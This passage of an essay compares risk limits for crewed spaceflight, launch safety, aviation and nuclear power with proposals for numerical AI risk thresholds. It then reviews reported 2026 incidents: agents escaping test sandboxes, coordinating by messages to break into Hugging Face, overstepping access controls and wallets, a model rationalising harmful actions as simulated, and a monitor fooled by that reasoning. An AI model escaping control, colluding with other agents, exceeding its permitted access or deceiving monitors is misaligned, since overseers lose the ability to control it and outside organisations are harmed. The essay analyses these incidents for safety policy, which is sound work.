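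These limits still influence designs, as SpaceX's changes to its capsule show. But NASA sets each limit at a level it hopes the planned vehicle can reach, so different missions get different limits. The British limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, applies to any industrial job. At their limits, a single space station mission carries nearly four times that risk and an Artemis landing about 33 times.

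NASA also relies on rules that do not require estimating a probability, such as the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which resembles the FAA's rule for airliners. SpaceX's lander makes this rule hard to meet, because astronauts on the Moon will have to ride an elevator to a hatch about 115 feet up and have no other way in if it fails. NASA is working with SpaceX on an alternative. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* notes that NASA has no means of rescuing a stranded crew.

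In February 2026 the safety panel warned that the plan for the first landing combined too many things NASA had never done, according to The Journal of Space Commerce. Two days later NASA added a flight to test docking with one or both landers in Earth orbit, and moved the first landing to 2028. Smaller steps give engineers a chance to find faults before the most dangerous mission. Benjamin and colleagues found that the Delta rocket, which engineers developed by replacing unreliable parts of the Thor, started with few of the hidden flaws that troubled newer designs. For the rockets they studied, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights. At two missions a year, Artemis would take 20 years to make that many flights, while an airliner can make them in a couple of weeks.

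### What the crews know

People usually defend these risks by saying that astronauts understand and accept them. Bob Behnken, one of the two astronauts on SpaceX's first crewed flight, had followed the engineers' decisions for more than five years and said he was comfortable with them. *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* (Wattles) reports that the four astronauts who flew around the Moon in April 2026 knew of a flaw in their heat shield, and that some experts had urged NASA not to put people on board.

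NASA refused to give the public a risk estimate for Artemis 2. Mission manager John Honeycutt said of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). In NASA's models, meteoroids and orbital debris are the greatest danger, but Honeycutt noted that the fatal Shuttle accidents had other causes. His caution is easier to defend than the false confidence of the 1980s. But without a published estimate, taxpayers and Congress cannot judge whether a mission is worth its risk, and nobody can later check NASA's estimate against the record.

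Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, died on Challenger. Feynman's strongest criticism of NASA managers' risk estimate was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. People can consent to a risk only if they are told honestly how large it is, even if the best estimate is a rough range.

### Risk to people on the ground

People living near a launch site or under a rocket's path have not agreed to take on risk, so the United States keeps their risk far lower than that of the people on board. By law, the FAA may regulate commercial launches only as far as necessary to protect the public and property. Congress has repeatedly extended a ban on most federal safety rules to protect the people on board, who instead receive a written warning of the risks and sign a consent form.

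The FAA limits the expected number of casualties, meaning people killed or seriously injured, from each launch. For falling debris, analysts consider each way the rocket could fail and each place the pieces could land, and multiply three quantities:

probability of the failure × area in which debris would injure people × people per unit of area

They then add up the results. Suppose a rocket has a 1-in-50 chance of breaking up over a region with 10 people per square kilometre, and its debris would injure anyone within a total of 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is

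0.02 × 0.0005 × 10 = 0.0001,

or one casualty in 10,000 such launches. That is exactly the current limit. A separate limit of one in a million per mission protects each individual, so that a launch company cannot meet the collective limit by placing a high risk on a few people.

Before 2016, the FAA applied a risk limit of 0.00003 separately to debris, toxic gases and explosive blast. A launch could meet all three limits and still have a total risk of 0.00009. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three hazards combined, and set a separate limit of 0.0001 for re-entry.

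Adding the hazards together makes sense, because a person on the ground does not care which one causes an injury. The permitted total rose by only about a tenth, but a launch whose risk came almost entirely from debris could now pose more than three times as much debris risk as before. SpaceX had already needed a waiver of the old debris limit for a launch in December 2015, according to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016).

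The per-mission risk limit for an Artemis astronaut is about 33,000 times the FAA's limit for any one member of the public. This gap is far wider than the factor of 1,000 that Chauncey Starr claimed to find between voluntary and involuntary risks. The gap is possible because launch operators can protect the public even when rockets are unreliable. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 launches failed, about 1 in 11. Operators keep people away, fly over the ocean and can destroy a rocket that goes off course. The crew is on board, so its safety depends on the vehicle and on any means of escape.

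As with the limits for aircraft, the total risk grows with traffic. If every launch were exactly at the limit, the expected rate would be one casualty every 50 years at 200 launches a year, and one every five years at 2,000. The FAA can also waive the limit for a new vehicle. SpaceX later requested a waiver for flights of its Starship rocket that almost reach orbit, and the agency published its decision as *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*.

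## Proposals for numerical risk limits on AI

Limits on AI risk can take two forms. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, such as NASA's limit of 1 in 30 for the death of an Artemis crew. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the developer must add certain safeguards if a model has it. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model can do but cannot reliably calculate how often people will use it to cause harm.

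*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave an early account of how risk thresholds and capability thresholds should work together. It advised companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Regulators also measure the computation used in training. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so the paper recommended using it only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

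These proposals start with risk because a capability threshold alone doesn't account for how likely harm is. Without knowing it, a company might accept far more risk from hacking than from biological threats. Committing to a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well. AI has few past accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists and criminals. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and Japanese specialists have the same worry about reactor targets. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that none of them controls the total. They conclude that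 until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

Developers have adopted about half of this advice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability or by estimated risk, and they mostly chose capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that capability thresholds were still the usual practice and that they often neglected likelihood.

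SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every capability threshold already depends on an unstated risk threshold. It describes a typical conversation in which one person thinks a model could well cause a million deaths, while the other puts the chance at 5 percent and considers that acceptable because holding AI back also has risks. More tests of the model would not settle whether 5 percent is too high.

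### From a risk threshold to safeguards

SaferAI's method for making the hidden number explicit appears in Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It has five steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, which is their name for a risk threshold. It combines a probability, a severity and a period, such as less than an X percent chance of $Y million in damage per year.
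2. Build scenarios that trace each step from the model's abilities to the harm, much as reactor analysts do with event trees.
3. Estimate the probability of each step, usually by surveying experts. They might be asked which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.
4. Derive pairs of limits from the scenarios. Once a model scores above a certain level on those tasks, its safeguards must reach a matching level.
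5. Measure both repeatedly, during training as well as after release. If the safeguards fall short, stop development until they catch up.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the tolerance for a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage is 1 percent a year. A developer estimates a 50 percent chance that a capable criminal group tries to use its model in a given year, a 20 percent chance that the group gets past the safeguards, a 25 percent chance that the break-in then works, and a 10 percent chance that the damage reaches $500 million:

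0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0025

The risk is 0.25 percent a year, well within the tolerance. A more capable model might raise the last two probabilities to 80 percent and 25 percent. The risk would then be 2 percent a year, and the developer would have to halve the group's chance of getting past the safeguards before releasing the model. Given any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguards, a developer can work out the third.

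*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. It acknowledges that linking test scores to real harm is still difficult, which is a major limitation because the fourth step depends on that link.

Ten months later, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) filled in the second and third steps. It treats a model's test score as an input to a risk calculation, whereas companies often present it as the result. A full calculation also needs to cover who would attack, what they would attack and how the steps depend on one another. In one arrangement the paper describes, developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the modelling, and regulators would compare the result with a tolerance set beforehand.

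Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries and found that each combines probabilities with rules that do not use them. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probabilistic assessments when certifying submarines, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar rules for the worst AI harms, whose probability they say must be zero. This is stricter than aviation's rule against single failures, which has never made the probability of a crash zero. They admit that nobody can give such guarantees for current models. Nobody can list every credible accident for a general-purpose system, models sometimes find ways around rules, and nobody can safely rehearse a loss of control.

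The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would require a mathematical proof that the most powerful systems are controllable. For the tier below, companies would have to show that the risk of major harm was under an authorised level, which the institute does not specify.

### The numbers people have proposed

Many proposals do not specify a number. *Taking control* (2023) asks developers for evidence that their models keep the risk of extinction below "an acceptable threshold". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the letters x and y in place of percentages in its threshold for misinformation.

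The best-known figure comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell puts the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year and reasons that the limit for human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast with Russell gives the limit as less than one in 100 million per year.

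*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs extinction against the economic growth that AI could bring. In one of its cases, AI carries a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction and could also cause extinction 50 years later if people cannot correct it. The gains justify the risk only if the chance that people will be unable to correct it is below 1.2 percent. This limit is far looser than Russell's, mainly because the calculation counts benefits. But under the same model, society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

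*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, uses 1 percent and 5 percent only as examples, to show how a table of probability and severity would work.

| Source | Harm | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | Adapted from a supposed nuclear limit |
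| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction after 50 years | 1.2 percent, once | Harm weighed against economic growth |
| Campos and colleagues | An attacker uses a language model to damage critical infrastructure | 10 percent a year | Example of the format |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | $500 million in economic damage | 1 percent a year | Invented example |
| Caputo and colleagues | "Serious" harm | 1 percent acceptable, 5 percent not; no period given | Example of a risk table |

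The examples are not suitable for adoption as they stand. A 10 percent annual chance of a successful attack on critical infrastructure means about a 65 percent chance of at least one within ten years.

Russell compares the extinction limit with what AI leaders say about their own technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives his range as 10 to 25 percent. But Amodei's estimate covers anything going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including outcomes short of extinction, and he gave no time period. Spread evenly over 30 years, 25 percent is about 1 percent a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limits. Russell gives a lower multiple of 100,000 to a million.

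Estimates from more systematic surveys are not much closer to the limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. According to a summary by Airia, a company that sells AI management software, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under current conditions, and gave none of the 24 less than a 5 percent chance even with practical precautions.

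*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates are close to guesswork. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. This is as good a reason to distrust a figure of 10^-8 as one of 25 percent, so the objection works against whichever side has the burden of proof. Unreliable estimates would prevent release if developers had to show that a model's risk was below a limit, and would prevent regulation if regulators had to show that it was above the limit.

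### Whether the borrowed figures are right

Several of these authors support their proposals with limits from aviation and nuclear power, and they often misquote them.

Koessler and colleagues correctly give the FAA's figure as one in a billion per flight hour for failure conditions. Campos and colleagues treat it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, although it applies to each failure condition separately. They also convert a billion hours into 114,155 "plane years", which assumes that an aircraft flies continuously. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to fly a billion hours.

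The British nuclear figures of 10^-4 and 10^-6 describe one person's yearly risk of death. Koessler and colleagues express them per plant-year, though they specify the death of a member of the public. Ziosi and colleagues repeat the figures without specifying whose death is meant, so 10^-6 looks like the yearly chance that a plant kills anyone. If 10,000 people each faced a yearly risk of 10^-6, the plant would be expected to kill one of them every 100 years rather than every million years.

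According to the Future of Life Institute, US regulators allow a nuclear plant only if a study puts its annual meltdown risk below one in a million. But the NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times higher, and it is not a requirement. The one-in-a-million figure came from a guideline for large radioactive releases that the NRC abandoned.

Russell's figure of one in ten million is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. The per-year unit is plausible, but Russell probably applied the figure to the wrong event. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a compilation of limits from many industries, lists 10^-7 a year as the French and Russian limit for large releases of radioactive material. Both countries' limit for core damage is 10^-5 a year.

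Correcting the mistake changes Russell's number more than his argument. Tightening 10^-4 by the same factor of 10 to 100 gives an extinction limit of 10^-5 to 10^-6 a year. A risk of 1 percent a year would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times too high.

### What companies and laws require

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), thresholds for AI were still mostly qualitative or tied to capabilities as of September 2026. It gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which describes the right danger but includes no number that a regulator could enforce consistently.

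*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which companies set out these thresholds. One company scored 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. It had promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but did not define the term, and it had no acceptance criteria for a model that pursues its own goals. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but sets no maximum probability for it.

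Many companies instead ask how much risk a new model adds to some baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This is a version of parity with a moving baseline. If each new model is allowed to add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, 20 releases could raise that chance by ten points, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this gradual accumulation, which is harder to notice because companies use different baselines.

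The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, among other ways. The rules apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the code commit to setting their own criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed, so each company chooses how much risk is acceptable. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They also commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each major risk, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

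American rules have instead set thresholds for computing power and severity of harm. A 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The act requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks but sets no maximum probability for them.

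### Dividing a limit among scenarios and developers

A limit on the risk to society has to cover all companies together. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussion usually concerns one company's procedures, while the public is exposed to the risk from all of them. A regulator would therefore have to divide the limit, as the British did with Concorde's. With ten scenarios and five developers, each developer's equal share for each scenario would be one-fiftieth of the limit. The last column of the table shows how many years one developer would have to operate without the event to confirm with 95 percent confidence that its risk is within that share.

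| Yearly limit for everyone | One developer's share for one scenario | Years to confirm the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 billion | 15 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 50 billion | 150 billion |

Observation cannot confirm any of these shares in time to be useful, so each would rest on a calculation. For the 1 percent limit, the calculation has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 5,000 from one of, say, 1 in 500. That is hard but not absurd, because a developer whose estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten, as reactor analysts' were in the 1980s, could aim for 1 in 50,000 to leave a tenfold margin.

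It would be hard for a developer to show that it meets Russell's limit. Suppose a biological attack requires five steps, and their combined probability must be no more than 1 in 5 billion a year. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, each can have a probability of at most about 1.1 percent. An assessor who estimates every step at half its true probability will get a combined estimate that is 1/32 of the true one. But the steps depend on one another, because a group skilled enough to complete the first is more likely to complete the rest. If completing the first step raises the chance of each of the other four to 10 percent, the true probability is almost 6,000 times the limit.

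Scenarios that nobody thought of are a bigger problem, as they are for aircraft. Analysts might miss a route to catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. To stay within the limit of 1 in 5 billion, they would have to be sure that the chance they had missed such a route was below 1 in 5 million. No analysis of a general-purpose system can support that much confidence.

Equal shares are also arbitrary. A sixth developer would either shrink everyone's share or raise the total, and a regulator might reasonably give more of the risk budget to a company whose models do more good. Applying the full limit separately to each company and each scenario, however, would allow 50 times the intended risk.

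### How the limit should fall as deaths rise

Most people would want a disaster that kills a million to be less probable than one that kills a thousand, but regulators disagree about how much less. They also set different limits for accidents that kill the same number of people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 10^-6, for British transport of dangerous substances, to 10^-11, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

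One simple rule is to keep the expected number of deaths constant, so that a disaster ten times larger must be ten times rarer. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 8 million times as many as an accident that kills 1,000. Starting from the looser British figure, the limit is

10^-6 ÷ (8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^-13 per year.

Farmer's original line for reactors, which required a release ten times larger to be about 32 times rarer, would give roughly 4 × 10^-17. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is too loose by either rule. It implies 80 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.001 for the British accident. Both rules also count extinction as 8 billion separate deaths and leave out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, which is a reason to set the limit even lower.

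The argument for a higher limit is that AI may also save lives. If it led to medicines that prevented 100,000 deaths a year, a government would find it hard to justify rejecting it over 80 expected deaths, unless it gave extinction much more weight than the death toll alone. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis because no other industry offers similar benefits. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to measure benefits in such analyses. That would work badly for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company that made it.

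The exact slope makes little practical difference for the largest harms, because nobody can calculate a risk of either 10^-8 or 10^-13. A limit in that range works as a ban until somebody finds another kind of evidence. The slope matters more for smaller harms. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best place to start, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. Analysts could then check their estimates against the recorded attacks.

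### Who should choose the limit

Government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define it for AI too, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to decide through a democratic process. NDTV reported from a summit in India that Russell has asked governments to set acceptable risk levels for each type of consequence.

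*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements, and they generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Companies profit from a high limit, and governments may want their own country's industry to win. No national regulator answers to everyone who would bear the risk, because those people live in many countries.

A government that sets a risk limit also has to check whether companies meet it. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator may have to make its own risk estimates, because companies have a reason to report low ones. To do so, the regulator needs staff who understand the models and access to what the companies know. Without these, the government would have to let companies judge their own compliance.

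## Whether the causes of improvement in aviation and nuclear power exist for AI

Numerical targets explain little of the fall in airline deaths, and they were only one influence on reactor safety. Safety also improved because people investigated accidents, kept proven designs, calculated where systems were weak and gave outsiders the power to demand changes. AI developers now do some of each, mostly voluntarily.

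### Accidents and near misses

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, copies of several models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they left one another messages on an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one team had noticed such messages, along with unauthorized internet access, in late May. When that server went down in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant these signs were, so they rebuilt the server and testing resumed. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning from Davis-Besse.

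OpenAI has since published a series of cases in which its models misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Many of the cases look more like near misses than accidents. That makes them useful, because US airlines improved after near misses as long as the danger was obvious.

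Anthropic searched its own hacking tests and found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

An airline usually knows within minutes that one of its aircraft has had a serious problem. AI developers have taken much longer:

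| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after |
| An OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 |

These disclosures do not yet amount to an observed rate. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so 19 is not a full count. Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate a rate, but the result depends on which runs are counted. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in about 24,000. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, a single run, among transcripts that the first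 search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious. That makes seven runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because it includes so many runs in which a break-in was never likely.

Developers also investigate themselves. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. The company deserves credit for correcting itself publicly, but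 its first account was more favorable to its models.

Both companies' cases have involved outside investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. This helped even before the investigation began, because while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts. But METR investigates by agreement with the company, whereas the NTSB has a legal right to investigate a crash.

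American airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and reactor owners must report many kinds of events to the NRC. AI developers have no comparable general duty in the United States. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, and that researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents before the company did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these incidents.

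Europe's code of practice goes further, giving a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the event, so it does not help with an incident that goes unnoticed for three months. The reports go to regulators, not the public. Model misbehavior that causes no breach or measurable harm does not clearly fit any category, so the code may not cover the near misses that airlines find so useful.

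The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a public monitor of AI incidents from news coverage. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event from an article, and an AI system wrote the explanation. Such records can show what journalists noticed, but they are poor evidence of why a model failed.

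AI also has nothing like an airworthiness directive to make one company's findings binding on others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, could only encourage other developers to do similar reviews. Some lessons do spread voluntarily. Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of other companies' incidents. It has also set new requirements for the suppliers who test its unreleased models. One of those suppliers had built all four faulty tests, and Anthropic's requirements would not protect another developer that hired it.

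### Service experience and design stability

Downer attributes the safety of airliners largely to huge amounts of flying in aircraft whose designs change slowly. AI systems are also used heavily, but their designs change quickly.

Experience accumulates far faster for AI than for reactors. The world's reactors have operated for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total. If some kind of failure had never happened in 481 million comparable AI runs, its rate would be below about 1 in 160 million runs, with 95 percent confidence. But the runs are comparable only if the model, its tasks and its safeguards stay roughly the same.

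The causes of improvement in aviation and nuclear power rarely last long in AI, because developers replace their models so quickly. Boeing has been revising the 737 since the 1960s, while OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and had GPT-6 Astra as its flagship model by mid-October.

Even an update numbered as a minor version can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The record of one version would therefore have been a bad guide to the next, and a later update could make behaviour worse instead of better.

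A model's behavior depends as much on its surroundings as on its version. When OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach with the instructions and supporting software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. A good record among customers therefore does not show that the same model is safe in an internal test, where developers often remove safeguards to find out what it can do.

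Another problem with testing AI is that a model may act differently if it concludes that a situation is artificial, whereas an aircraft engine responds to a bird in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might have behaved better on the real internet, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

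Some design stability remains because successive models come from similar training methods. The kinds of failure therefore carry over from one model to the next better than their rates do. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before its incidents. For example, an earlier model rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic found that adding training aimed at better behaviour reduced this sort of biased reasoning, and it can apply that lesson to later models.

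Developers can also keep the barriers around a model fairly constant, even when they replace the model. Isolated test environments and network controls are ordinary engineering, and developers accumulate experience with them. But each new model may be better at breaking out. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment from which its agents escaped, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. A barrier's good record against weaker models is therefore little evidence that it will hold against stronger ones.

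Airlines check recordings of ordinary flights for safety problems, and AI developers can do something similar with conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to find misbehaviour from users' responses. Sheahan argues that some failures appear only in real use, however extensive the tests. The method works best for failures that users notice and object to, and less well for actions that nobody in the conversation can see.

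Slower releases would give developers more time to learn from each model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release next, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown. Like aircraft makers, AI companies lose money and trust after an incident, but they also risk losing customers to a rival if they delay releases.

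### What calculations and safety cases can establish

A probabilistic risk assessment covers only the accidents that analysts have listed. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one. Reactor analysts likewise took fires more seriously after Browns Ferry. Their lists are still incomplete after 50 years of work, even though reactors do far fewer things than a general-purpose model.

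Copies of one model are an obvious source of common-cause failures. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of a test environment. If they work independently, the chance that at least one gets out is about 10 percent, and the expected number of escapes is 0.1. If the first copy to get out instead leaves instructions that all the others follow, the chance of at least one escape is unchanged, but the expected number rises to about 95.

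Something like this happened at OpenAI, where agents shared ways to reach the internet. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, so the copies did not all fail together. Their behaviour was partly correlated, but nobody has the data to estimate how strongly.

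The same problem affects monitors, which are often AI models too. Suppose that a model behaves dangerously in 1 run in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1 dangerous run in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous run gets past the monitor once in 100,000 runs. But if a fifth of the dangerous runs involve a false belief that also convinces the monitor, the rate is at least

10^-3 × 0.2 = 2 × 10^-4,

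or one in 5,000, which is 20 times worse. Anthropic found a case of this when it tested a new monitor on its old transcripts. The monitor read the reasoning that Mythos 5 had written down, accepted that the environment was simulated, and missed the worst incident. It caught the others, and a separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

The probability of deliberate misuse is even harder to calculate. Rasmussen's team left out sabotage, Japan's goal for large radioactive releases excludes terrorist attacks, and aircraft certification does not assign a probability to hijacking. Attacks are central to many of the AI scenarios that worry people most. Installing a better backup does not change how often a pump fails, but a criminal who finds one route blocked may look for another. Past attack rates are therefore a weak guide to the risk after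 a developer changes its safeguards.

Since a complete calculation is not possible, developers can make a safety case, as British nuclear operators do. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. It can include probabilities but does not have to. Its main advantage is that a critic can find the step on which the conclusion depends.

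Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traced this claim to its evidence, which was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. People who work closely with a model may well be right about it, but these employees share an employer and much of the same experience, so their answers are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

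A different kind of safety case assumes that the model will misbehave and argues that it could not do much damage, which is close to the fail-safe rule in aviation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do this on a small scale, but could not make these operations very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. This kind of analysis needs repeating with each generation of models, whereas an aircraft's safety analysis can stay valid for decades.

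The incidents also suggest that rules against single failures would be easier to transfer to AI than probabilities. In Anthropic's tests, the open internet connection was a hidden failure. The developer had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so once the connection was open, the main remaining barrier was the model's own restraint. A rule that no single configuration mistake may expose outside systems would have covered this case without requiring an estimate of how often such mistakes occur.

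### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

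Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers.

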